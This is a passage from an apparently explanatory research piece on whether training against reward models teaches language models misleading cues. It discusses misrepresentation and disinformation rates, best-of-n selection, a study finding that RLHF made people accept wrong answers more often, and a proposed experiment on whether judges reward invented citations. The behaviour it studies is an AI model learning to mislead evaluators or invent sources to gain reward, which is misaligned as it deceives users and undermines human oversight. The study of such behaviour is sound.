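| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
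| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look dramatic. The 57% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. The trained model's pitches won almost exactly half of their comparisons with the original model's, so misrepresentation can't have produced many extra sales. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is more convincing, but Llama's fell. None of these measures counts citations, consensus phrases or claims of verification.

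Another version of the training, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave similar results overall. Real people chose sales pitches from the Llama model trained this way over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so training to please the simulated audience also made the pitches somewhat more appealing to people.

Picking among a model's messages can make a cue more common without changing the model that writes them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a method in which a fine-tuned model writes several messages and a second model, trained with reinforcement learning, picks the best. If 5% of the written messages contain a cue, and the second model always picks a message with the cue when there is one, the cue would appear in 34% of picked messages when there are eight to choose from and 56% when there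 are sixteen. A weaker preference would have a smaller effect.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports how well people could evaluate a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the training, their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a text and by 18% on programming tasks. The researchers had not set out to train a misleading model, so the results show that ordinary training can make errors harder for people to spot. They don't show which cues a model judge would reward.

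### Testing the reward directly

An experiment could train one copy of a policy against an older judge that rewards citations and another against a 2026 judge that penalizes invented ones. For each judge, a control copy would train under the same conditions, except that a program would remove all references from its answers before scoring, so the reward could not depend directly on them. If a copy cited more than its control, the judge's response to references would be the cause.

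Researchers could count the references in the policy's answers throughout training, using questions that don't ask for sources, and check which references exist and support the claim. This would show whether the policy is learning to cite real sources or to invent them. They could repeat the test with consensus phrases and claims of verification. They could also start from two versions of the policy, one fine-tuned on examples with the cue and the other on the same examples without it, to see how much the result depends on what the policy had already learned to write.
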